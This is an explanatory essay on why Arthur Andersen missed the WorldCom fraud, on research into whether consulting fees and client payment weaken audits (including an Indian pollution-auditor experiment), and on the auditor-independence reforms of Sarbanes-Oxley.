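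When someone at WorldCom did point out a shortfall, Andersen could be too easily reassured. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, told Andersen's engagement manager in early 2002 that the wireless division had set aside too little for bad debts. He answered that the company had enough accruals overall. She found no tests in Andersen's working papers to support this.

### Why steady figures reassured Andersen

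Each quarter Andersen compared WorldCom's figures with those of earlier periods and looked for unusual changes. In 2001 it did this partly with a software program. Melvin Dick, the engagement partner, told Congress in July 2002 that the program had given no indication that the team needed to do more work.

Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, aimed to prevent any change that might attract attention. If WorldCom had reported its true line costs, the ratio of those costs to revenue would have jumped to about 50 percent, and Andersen would have asked why. Sullivan kept the ratio at 42 percent, so Andersen's test, which looked only for changes, found nothing.

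Comparing WorldCom with other companies could have worked better. Line costs at Sprint, a competitor, averaged over 49 percent of revenue while WorldCom reported about 42 percent. Lower costs at WorldCom were possible, since it claimed that its mergers had made its network more efficient. But it was hard to explain why the ratio stayed the same quarter after quarter while prices fell and leased capacity sat unused. Andersen had won WorldCom's business partly by promoting its knowledge of the telecommunications industry.

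The team also made mistakes with the software, in several cases comparing figures for WorldCom Group, one part of the business, with figures for the whole company from another quarter. Beresford and colleagues could not tell whether the software would have found anything if the team had used it correctly.

### The ledger that Andersen could not search

Andersen knew that top-side entries were risky and asked WorldCom for a list of the significant ones every quarter. Beresford and colleagues found no such list in the working papers they saw. They did find a record of a January 2000 meeting, after which Andersen concluded that WorldCom had made no unusual adjustments in 1999. Dick told Congress that Andersen had missed the capitalised costs partly because WorldCom never gave it the entries.

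The entries were all in WorldCom's computerised general ledger, its main record of transactions. Andersen apparently asked for access several times, and Myers refused. He wrote in April 1999 that WorldCom had "fought" the auditors over this for two years.

A search would probably have found something quickly. Headquarters staff had made hundreds of very large entries without proper documents, many for round amounts such as $334,000,000 and $560,000,000. Robert Pierson, who worked on expenses in WorldCom's operations, got full access to the accounting system in May 2002 for another project. He found the capitalised line costs in about ten minutes.

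Pierson had already noticed that the line costs WorldCom published did not match its internal figures, which gave him an advantage. He did not know that the accounting was wrong, because the entries carried the vague label "prepaid capacity". But an auditor who saw a $560 million entry with that label could have asked for the supporting documents, and WorldCom had none.

WorldCom's refusal to open the ledger was itself a warning, because auditing standards list denied access to records as a possible sign of fraud. Every quarter, Ebbers, Sullivan, Myers and Stephanie Scott, the vice president of financial reporting, gave Andersen letters stating that Andersen had received all financial records. Andersen had good reason to know this was false. It could not force WorldCom to open the ledger, but it could have refused to sign the audit opinion until WorldCom did.

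Andersen apparently did not even tell the audit committee that it could not see the ledger. The committee was a weak safeguard, since in some years it met for only three to five hours in total and its members did not understand Andersen's audit method. But when they heard about the capitalised costs in June 2002, they acted within days, and they might have done the same if Andersen had told them about the ledger.

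Someone on the audit team had doubts. A handwritten note from a risk meeting in December 2001 mentions manual journal entries and contains the question, "How deep are we going?" Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that any tests followed.

### A warning from Britain

Andersen had received a specific warning more than a year before that meeting. In April 2000 WorldCom's headquarters released an accrual and cut the line costs of a unit based in England by $33.6 million. Steven Brabbs, who was responsible for the unit's accounts, asked what justified the change. Myers and Yates said Sullivan had ordered it but gave no details. Brabbs refused to put the entry in the company's British statutory accounts and reported it to Andersen's team in the UK.

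In October the British auditors told their American colleagues that local managers thought the unit's line costs were too low by $33.6 million. The amount was only about 1 percent of the improper releases in 1999 and 2000. But Andersen learned from it that headquarters had made a top-side entry the local accountants could not support, and had left that entry out when Andersen asked to see such entries.

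Andersen's engagement manager in the United States appears to have asked WorldCom's senior managers about it. He then wrote a cryptic note in which he mentioned unusual charges of $170 million in the UK, some of them for international line costs, and said that WorldCom "forgot to tell us". Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that he asked for documents.

The managers' explanation may have sounded reasonable. Even Brabbs thought the release might be legitimate if headquarters had made a balancing entry. The obvious next step was to ask to see that entry, which WorldCom's books did not contain. Andersen instead relied on the word of the people whose decision Brabbs had questioned. Myers reprimanded Brabbs for talking to the auditors and told him not to do it again.

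### What WorldCom hid from Andersen

Dick had good grounds for complaining about missing information. In August 2001 Andersen sent WorldCom a list of the tests it planned on capital spending, including tests of unfinished projects. WorldCom had put $544 million of line costs in the account for unfinished projects. Within days its staff moved the money to another account and divided it into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. They moved another $560 million in September, before Andersen did its testing in October and November.

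WorldCom also altered a revenue report. After the third quarter of 2001, headquarters adjustments to revenue had reached $299 million. Staff prepared a version for Andersen that moved $211 million of this into the sales regions' figures. They also spread the revenue over July, August and September, which removed a suspicious jump at the end of the quarter. Scott said she was putting revenue where it belonged. Two of the employees who made the changes said the aim was to avoid questions from Andersen. Emails calling Andersen's version the "Special MonRev" (short for monthly revenue) support their account, as does the fact that senior managers got the original.

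Managers decided which employees could speak to Andersen and what they could discuss. Yates reportedly threatened to throw one employee out of the window if he showed certain figures to the auditors. People in several accounting groups knew about the capitalised line costs, and some refused to help with the entries, but there is no evidence that any of them told Andersen. Even Brabbs knew only about his own unit.

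Sullivan and Myers both told the new auditor, KPMG, that Andersen had not known. Sullivan had no obvious reason to protect Andersen at that point. He was trying to persuade KPMG and the board to accept the accounting, and saying that Andersen had approved it would have helped him.

WorldCom's concealment explains much of why Andersen missed the fraud, but some of it worked only because of how Andersen ran the audit. WorldCom could move the $544 million before Andersen's tests because Andersen had announced them. It could leave entries off a list because Andersen relied on lists from the managers who made the entries. WorldCom also failed to hide the British accrual, and Andersen knew that WorldCom had refused to open the ledger.

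### How WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries

The fraud became public because of Cooper's internal audit team, which had also missed a clue six months earlier. The team reported mostly to Sullivan and concentrated on WorldCom's operations, partly to avoid repeating Andersen's work. In December 2001 it received a chart that listed $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate". Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, asked what the spending was. Someone then revised the chart, and the team's final report gave $174 million instead, with a footnote that the figure excluded "line costs".

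Cooper's team began a new audit of capital spending in May 2002. On 29 May the director who tracked this spending mentioned "prepaid capacity" entries of about $800 million a quarter. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she continued. Gene Morse, another of her managers, found the first entry soon after he got access to the computerised journal entries.

On 17 June Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking for the documents that supported the entries. The employee who had made one of the entries referred them to Yates or Myers, and Yates referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

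KPMG had replaced Andersen a month earlier. KPMG's partner told Sullivan that the accounting was wrong, and the audit committee met on 20 June. Four days later Andersen joined another meeting by telephone, agreed with KPMG and withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom announced the error the next day.

Cooper's team looked at the entries in the ledger, picked out a large one and asked for the documents. Substantive tests like this are ordinary audit work, but Andersen had chosen to do few of them.

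### How strong is the case against Andersen?

Andersen's staff refused to speak to Beresford and colleagues, who saw only some of the firm's papers for 1999 to 2001. Many of their criticisms are that they found no evidence Andersen had tested something. A missing file could explain some of these gaps, and an interview might have explained others. Their findings about the ledger and the altered reports are more reliable because they come largely from WorldCom's emails and employees.

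WorldCom's new board also had some interest in sharing the blame with its former auditor. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which advised the investigation on accounting, was a competitor of Andersen's and had sold consulting to WorldCom. But the report is much harsher about WorldCom's managers, and it criticises the old board severely. In its later order against Dick, the SEC, which had the power to demand evidence, also faulted Andersen for testing too little.

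Whether WorldCom could sue Andersen was a separate question. The bankruptcy court's examiner, former US attorney general Richard Thornburgh, had to find claims that could recover money from insiders or outsiders. *Third and Final Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2004) summarises his findings and the potential claims.

### What the fees can explain

At Enron, the fees could have been a motive for accepting accounting that Andersen's own experts had called wrong. At WorldCom, nobody is known to have asked an Andersen expert whether the company could capitalise line costs, so the audit team had no known advice to overrule. Without evidence that Andersen knew about the fraud, we can't say that WorldCom paid Andersen to ignore it.

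The fees might still have made Andersen less careful. It may have sold the audit cheaply to keep the consulting work and then saved on testing. The low price and Andersen's talk of an "investment" fit this explanation. But Andersen said it did more audit work than it billed for, and audit firms used controls-based audits for many other clients. The method was cheaper than detailed testing whether or not a client bought consulting.

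Money could have discouraged Andersen from arguing with WorldCom over the ledger. WorldCom paid it an average of about $21 million a year. As with Enron, this was a tiny share of the firm's revenue, around 0.2 percent, but the client mattered far more to the local office and the partner in charge.

The partner could have given way over the ledger without believing that the accounts were false. Andersen rated the risk of fraud as low, which suggests that the team thought fraud was unlikely, so a quarrel with the client may have seemed the greater danger.

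The same partner might have accepted WorldCom's refusal to provide the ledger even with no consulting fees at stake. Sullivan had an excellent reputation, and *CFO* magazine had given him an award in 1998. Andersen had also known the company for years and was used to working without the ledger. The WorldCom case alone doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. It would help to know whether Andersen accepted similar refusals from clients that bought little besides an audit.

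## Do audits get worse when the client pays, or pays for consulting too?

Enron and WorldCom both bought a great deal of consulting from Andersen and both got bad audits, but two cases cannot show that the consulting fees were to blame. Researchers have compared companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors with companies that bought little, and auditors hired and paid by the client with auditors chosen and paid by someone else. The evidence that consulting fees make audits worse is weak and disputed. There is stronger evidence that audits are worse when companies hire and pay their own auditors, though the best of it comes from audits of polluting factories in India.

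People often confuse these questions with whether Andersen was a worse firm than its rivals. The most direct comparison found no difference, but it used a measure that can make a lax auditor look good.

### Consulting fees and convenient profits

Once the SEC made companies disclose what they paid their auditors, researchers could compare large numbers of companies. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson looked for signs of earnings management, in which managers use the freedom that accounting rules allow to report the profit they want. They took the fees from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. According to the working-paper version, companies filed these statements between 5 February and 15 June 2001.

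One sign that managers may have slightly adjusted the figures is a profit that only just meets or beats analysts' forecasts. Any one company might do this by chance, but managers who can adjust their figures have a strong reason to make them reach the forecast.

Another sign is a large "discretionary accrual". Researchers use "accruals" broadly to mean the gap between a company's profit and the cash it took in, which depends partly on estimates. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million on $70 million of cash, so its accruals are $30 million. If a statistical model predicts accruals of $20 million for a business of that kind, the remaining $10 million is discretionary. A manager may have invented it, or it may reflect something about the company that the model doesn't capture.

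Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to barely meet or beat profit forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals, both those that raised profit and those that lowered it. Companies that paid higher audit fees were less likely to show these patterns. But buying non-audit services was not associated with hitting the other profit targets in the study.

Investors seemed to dislike large non-audit fees a little. On the day companies disclosed their fees, shares in those with larger non-audit fees than expected tended to do worse than their peers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports this as "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a worse audit.

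The main results did not hold up well. In *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the tests with some changes, most importantly adjusting the accruals for each company's performance. This matters because a fast-growing company often has large accruals for innocent reasons, such as customers who have bought goods but not yet paid. It may also need a new computer system and buy it from its auditor. Consulting and accruals would then rise together even if nobody had manipulated the accounts.

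With the adjustment, the accrual results changed. The link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts was no longer statistically significant, and the share price results also differed. Ashbaugh and colleagues concluded that the original findings were "sensitive to research design choices", and found no systematic evidence that auditors gave up their independence for consulting work.

### Warnings and restatements

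Accruals are an indirect way to judge an auditor, because managers prepare the accounts. A more direct test is whether the auditor delivers bad news. An auditor that seriously doubts a company will survive the next year has to say so in a "going-concern" opinion. Managers dislike these opinions because they can frighten lenders and customers, so an auditor that wanted to please a client would be tempted to leave the warning out.

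DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant association between auditors' willingness to give such warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held under several changes of method. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* covers manufacturers in financial trouble and reaches the same result for non-audit fees. Companies in that sample that paid higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning. One would expect the opposite if the fee bought silence, though auditors may simply charge more when a company is in trouble.

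These results are useful, but neither Enron nor WorldCom would have shown up in a study of this kind. Both companies reported healthy but false profits in the last annual accounts that Andersen approved, so there was little apparent reason for a going-concern warning.

Restatements come closer to the failures at Enron and WorldCom, because a company that restates is admitting that its auditor approved wrong figures. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the fees of companies that restated with those of similar companies that did not, for 1995 to 2000. They had detailed fees, so they could separate the kinds of service:

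- Designing and installing financial information systems had no significant positive association with restatements.
- Internal audit work had none either.
- Tax services went with fewer restatements.
- Services that the data did not specify went with more restatements.

The larger companies accounted for most of the significant associations. Kinney and colleagues took the tax result as a sign that a company can benefit from buying tax services from its own auditor, perhaps because the auditor learns something useful. The result for unspecified services is harder to interpret because nobody knows what the companies bought. Andersen's advice on the Raptors was not tax work, internal auditing or a computer system, so similar work might well have been counted as unspecified. The study therefore gives little support to the fear that an auditor who does the internal audit will miss errors, but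 it doesn't rule out the concern about auditors who help design a client's deals.

### Why the fee data can't settle the question

Even a strong and reliable correlation between consulting fees and bad accounts would not show that the fees corrupted the auditor. Companies decide how much consulting to buy, and a company going through a merger needs more advice and also has messier accounts. A dishonest chief financial officer might buy consulting to make the auditor more lenient. The fees would matter in that case, but he might have produced false accounts without buying any consulting.

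The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that the fees are harmless either. An auditor who also does a company's tax returns may understand the company better and be more reluctant to upset it. If the two effects are about the same size, a study that averages across companies will find no effect, even though some audits got better and others got worse.

Studies may also find no link between non-audit fees and audit quality because the measures they use, going-concern opinions and discretionary accruals, lack the power to detect one. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises this possibility and traces it to DeFond and colleagues themselves. An auditor can also test less without changing the opinion it signs. Andersen's opinion on WorldCom would have looked the same if the firm had done three times the work and still found nothing.

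The way early studies measured fees is also a problem. They mostly used the ratio of non-audit fees to total fees, as the accounting researcher David Larcker explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?*. The ratio was about 52 percent for Enron in 2000 and 78 percent for WorldCom over three years. By this measure WorldCom was the more worrying client, yet Enron was the client for which Andersen approved accounting its own experts had rejected. A small company that pays $200,000 for its audit and $800,000 for consulting has a higher ratio than either, but few large audit firms would risk much to keep it.

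How much the auditor would lose if the client left seems a better measure, and the local office is the natural place to measure it. Companies did not yet have to publish their audit fees when Reynolds and Francis wrote *Does Size Matter?* (2000), so they estimated how much of a local office's business each client provided. They found no sign that the Big Five's offices were more lenient with their large clients. If anything, the offices were stricter with them, which Reynolds and Francis attributed to the greater damage that a large client's failure would do to the firm's reputation.

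That finding fits DeAngelo's argument about reputation, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that any office would have behaved as Houston did with such a client. But the study describes the average office, and an office can be careful with most of its big clients and still give way to one that its partners have built their careers on. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) reports that the head of Andersen's Enron team spent all of his working time on Enron. Few partners in a broad sample would have depended so heavily on one client.

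*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* reviews 40 years of research and concludes that there is "no smoking gun evidence" linking nonaudit services to audit failures. It also finds that these services can harm the appearance of independence, and that this may be more than a matter of perception, because companies that pay their auditors large nonaudit fees have lower share prices. Both conclusions can be true because most of the studies, as Ghosh (2009) notes, test whether auditors are actually independent, while share prices reflect what investors believe. Investors could be wrong about the fees, or they could have noticed a risk that the accounting measures miss.

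### Polluting factories and the auditors they hired

A better test would change how auditors get their work and then compare their reports with the truth. That is hard to do with company accounts, partly because there are so few other hiring arrangements to compare. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

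A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia examined a similar question in credit ratings. It compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to create the comparison they needed. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and send the results to the factory and the regulator.

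Everyone involved told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could take on at most 15 factories, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

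The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. For the other half, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the factory.
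3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the ordinary system. The auditors there did not expect these checks, and the results did not affect their pay. This let the researchers see how inaccurate ordinary audit reports were.

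### What the auditors reported

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean.

The table compares the two systems at the end of the second year. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it. The last row is the share of the auditors' readings within the limit minus the same share for the re-checkers.

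| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings wrongly reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the re-checks found.

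Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system. The difference therefore came largely from the terms on which the auditors worked, rather than from the reform attracting more honest auditors.

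Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution. In a survey of both groups about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance.

This result is less certain than the one about the auditors, because a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system strongly influenced it. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall was about half as large. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

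The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the way the regulator punished violations suggests why. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in under 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much more dangerous to a very dirty factory than to a slightly dirty one. If the regulator had punished nobody, better audits might have changed only the auditors' reports.

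### What the experiment cannot separate

The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how much of the auditors' improved honesty came from ending direct payment by the factories. Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the random assignment can't separate the effects of the central fund, the factories' loss of choice over their auditor, the re-checks and the higher pay. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

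Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would do little alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the factory still chooses the auditor, it can still choose a lenient one. If the factory can't choose its auditor but nobody checks the auditor's work, the two can agree on a bribe.

There is some evidence about the individual parts of the reform. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump in the ordinary group. This suggests that the bonus worked, but everyone in the reformed group got it at the same time, so another change for them that January could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. In the ordinary system, auditors who had recently had a re-check at one of their clients filed more accurate reports, even though their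 clients still chose and paid them.

Higher pay alone was probably not enough. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the reform raised the average fee by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have taken the extra money and kept making up numbers unless he feared being caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

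The old rules in Gujarat already forced factories to change auditors after three years and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licences. Those rules were not enough to produce honest reports while factories still chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

Duflo and colleagues were cautious about how far this carries over to company accounts. They thought that audit firms have more reason to protect their reputations when the market has only a few large ones, but that recent American history showed this was not enough without oversight. They also suggested assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because learning a client's books is expensive.

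A bigger difference is that a second engineer can repeat a measurement in the same pipe. Some audit questions can be re-checked in a similar way, and a re-check of WorldCom's largest ledger entries would have given a clear answer. But whether Enron could assess the four Raptors together depended on rules and judgement, and two honest accountants might have disagreed. Paying auditors by how closely they match a re-check works less well when the re-check is also an opinion.

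### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

The worst of the Gujarat auditors invented readings, so they must have known what they were doing. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have long argued that bias auditors don't notice is a more common problem in accounting than deliberate misreporting. In Duflo and colleagues' summary of this view, auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

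Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested a version of this question in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. They gave people the same information about a company that was up for sale and had them value it on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. Those acting for the seller gave higher values. To check whether this was simple loyalty, the experimenters also asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy. The bias remained, so the participants seem to have believed their own slanted valuations.

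If this is how auditors go wrong, heavy penalties will deter them less than one would hope, because people don't expect to be punished for opinions they sincerely hold. This would also help explain why Andersen's executives kept Enron as a client in February 2001.

The experiments show that this bias exists, but not how large it is in an ordinary audit. The company was fictional, the relationship lasted for one short session, and nobody stood to lose a licence or face a lawsuit. A real audit has a rulebook, working papers and a second partner who reviews the main judgements, all of which might correct the bias. But a real audit partner may also spend years with the same managers, and the bias could grow over that time.

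The experiments also don't isolate the effect of payment, since participants leaned toward the side they were acting for. An auditor paid from a central fund might also come to see things the client's way after five years of working closely with its finance staff. The Gujarat results are only partly reassuring on this point, because auditors there spent about three days a year at each factory.

The case against client payment is strong where an auditor can make things up without being caught, and plausible but less certain where an honest auditor has to judge a difficult question. Re-checks like those in Gujarat might have exposed how little Andersen tested at WorldCom. Andersen's approval of the Raptors is closer to what Moore and colleagues studied.

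### Andersen's earlier failures

Andersen already had a bad record when Enron collapsed. The best-known case was Waste Management, a rubbish collection company whose accounts for 1992 to 1996 Andersen had approved. According to *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (Cahan, Zhang and Veenman, 2011), the SEC accused Andersen of issuing false and misleading audit reports and obtained a permanent injunction forbidding it to break the securities laws again. The injunction came in June 2001, after Andersen's last full audit of Enron but before its audit of WorldCom's 2001 accounts.

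Andersen had also audited Sunbeam, a household appliance maker that had to restate its accounts in 1998. In 2001 Andersen agreed to pay $110 million to settle a lawsuit by Sunbeam's shareholders. In 2002 it agreed to pay $217 million over its audits of the Baptist Foundation of Arizona, a religious charity that took in savings from thousands of church members and collapsed in 1999. The New York Times ran the headline "From Sunbeam to Enron: Andersen's Reputation Suffers" on 23 November 2001, before Enron filed for bankruptcy.

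Other large audit firms have similarly alarming lists. Ernst & Young agreed in 1999 to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, a travel and property company, more than Andersen's Sunbeam and Baptist Foundation settlements combined. A firm with thousands of clients will have some terrible audits even if it is no worse than average. Comparing the firms requires knowing how often each one failed.

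### Andersen beside its rivals

Eisenberg and Macey compared restatements by Andersen's clients with those by clients of the other large audit firms, using about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After adjusting for client size, region, industry and year, they found that Andersen's clients did not restate significantly more often. Restatements rose sharply during the period, but Andersen's share of them stayed about the same.

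If the firms really were alike, the cause probably lay in something they had in common. Eisenberg and Macey describe several changes in the 1990s that made bad audits less costly to all of them:

- In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue outsiders such as auditors for merely helping a company to deceive them.
- In 1995 Congress made securities fraud lawsuits harder to start. It also limited what many defendants would have to pay if the company itself was bankrupt.
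- Audit firms became limited liability partnerships, so partners had less to lose from a colleague's mistakes and less reason to watch each other.

Consulting grew over the same years. On this view Andersen was unlucky in its clients, or in which of them got caught.

I would not put too much weight on the finding, though. Large companies restate rarely, so even 1,000 of them may be too few to reveal a moderate difference between audit firms. A firm-wide average can also hide one bad office. And a restatement happens only after someone finds the error, so a strict auditor who makes clients correct last year's accounts can have more restatements than a lax one who leaves errors alone.

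Some hidden fraud came to light when Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large public companies. After November 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices examined those companies much more closely than others. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before then, so the new scrutiny could not have influenced whether managers committed them.

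If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, but close scrutiny exposed it at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at only 1 in 100 other companies, then ordinary scrutiny must have missed at least two frauds out of three. The actual estimates of the chance of detection in normal times range from 29 to 52 percent, depending on how fraud is defined, with a best estimate of one third.

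Misconduct surfaced roughly two to three and a half times as often at former Andersen clients as elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to scrutiny, and their estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. To support this assumption, they cite Eisenberg and Macey's comparison and a 2005 study of matched companies, which also found no link between being audited by Andersen and restating. They also tested the assumption on their own sample.

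But lax auditing by Andersen could also explain the gap. If Andersen missed or tolerated more misconduct than its rivals did, the new auditors would have had more to find. The earlier restatement counts can't rule this out, because they come from years when Andersen was still the auditor.

Other findings that Dyck and colleagues cite leave the same doubt. New auditors charged former Andersen clients more the longer Andersen had audited them, and smaller clients reported lower discretionary accruals after they switched. Both findings could mean that the new auditors were correcting Andersen's careless work, or that they were nervous about taking on any former Andersen client. These clients got so much extra scrutiny that it surely explains some of the gap, but whether it explains all of it is an open question.

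### Did investors punish Andersen's other clients?

DeAngelo's argument holds only if a scandal at one client hurts the auditor's standing with its other clients. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) looked for this effect in the share prices of Andersen's other clients. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed many Enron documents. Over the next three days, those clients' shares fell more than the market's movements would explain, and shares of the Houston office's clients fell most. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now trusted Andersen's audits less.

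*The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* questions whether the fall reflected a loss of reputation or other news at the time. It cites press reports that share prices in general fell that week. A general fall would not matter much, because studies like this one subtract the movement of the whole market. It would matter more if Andersen's clients were concentrated in industries whose shares fell especially sharply. The Houston office, for example, had many energy clients, whose shares could fall for reasons unrelated to their auditor.

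Later events are even harder to interpret because when prosecutors indicted Andersen in March, its clients faced the cost of quickly finding a new auditor. That would have lowered their value however good their old audits were.

Investors may also have reacted more strongly to the shredding than to the false accounts. Enron announced in early November that it would restate four years of accounts, all of which Andersen had approved. The fall that Chaney and Philipich reported came two months later, after the news about the shredding. If so, the risk to its reputation gave Andersen a stronger reason to keep its files than to audit Enron properly.

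## What did the law change after 2002, and has it worked?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud. The Act stopped audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave audit committees the power to hire and pay the auditor, and set up a public body to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors. Audits have probably improved since then, but it is hard to tell how much the Act contributed. The inspectors' results, the most widely used measure of audit quality, have become harder to trust.

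### The fight over the 2000 rule

The SEC had tried to restrict consulting by auditors two years before the Act. Under its chairman, Arthur Levitt, it at first favoured banning several services outright. Andersen, KPMG and Deloitte fought the proposal. Other firms had less to lose, and Investment Executive's *SEC to hold open meeting on auditor independence* reported in November 2000 that some were looking to spin off their consulting divisions. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, took Andersen's side and wrote to Levitt in September 2000 to defend the integrated audit. The PBS programme *Frontline* later reported that David Duncan had helped to draft the letter.

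The final rule was a compromise with the largest firms, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's New Rules on Auditor Independence*. The SEC pointed out that existing rules already restricted seven of the nine services on the final rule's list. It also made concessions on two of the most contested services. An audit firm could still install a client's financial computer systems under certain conditions, and it could do up to 40 percent of a large client's internal audit work.

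The SEC did get companies to disclose the fees they paid their auditors. Palmrose and Saul (2001), in *The Push for Auditor Independence*, saw the rule as an attempt to restructure the accounting profession, but the disclosure requirement did not have that effect at Enron. From the spring of 2001 any shareholder could read that Enron paid Andersen more for other work than for the audit, and the arrangement continued until Enron collapsed.

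### What Sarbanes-Oxley required

Most of the Act's provisions on auditors correspond to something that went wrong at Enron or WorldCom:

| Part of the Act | What it requires | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Section 201 | Audit firms may not sell audit clients certain services, including internal auditing, financial systems design and valuations | Andersen was Enron's outside auditor, internal auditor and consultant |
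| Section 202 | The audit committee must approve any other services in advance | Several Enron directors thought Andersen's fees unimportant |
| Section 203 | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over after five years | Duncan's standing depended on Enron |
| Section 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance officers worked on that audit within the past year | Enron hired at least 86 Andersen accountants |
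| Section 301 | The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor | In practice, managers did this |
| Section 303 | Officers and directors may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor | WorldCom altered reports before Andersen saw them |
| Section 404 | Managers must assess the company's internal controls, and the auditor must check their assessment | WorldCom's headquarters overrode its controls |
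| Title I | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines audit firms | The profession had mostly policed itself |

Before the PCAOB existed, large audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001, and Andersen published the favourable result in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt.

The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) filled in the law's details and also stopped firms from rewarding audit partners for selling other services to the companies they audited. That removed one reason for a partner in Duncan's position to be lenient with a client, though his career could still depend on keeping that client.

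Some of the provisions would have done little at Enron. Duncan took over the audit in 1997, so a five-year limit would not have removed him before the company collapsed at the end of 2001. When a partner rotates off, the successor can come from the same office, as Duncan did when he replaced Stephen Goddard. The one-year wait before joining a client covers only a few senior posts, so a junior auditor can still join the client's finance staff straight away and be promoted later.

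Section 303 also added less than it seems to, because SEC rules already prohibited officers and directors from lying to auditors. The Act extended that ban to coercion and manipulation. WorldCom's managers had broken the earlier rules for years.

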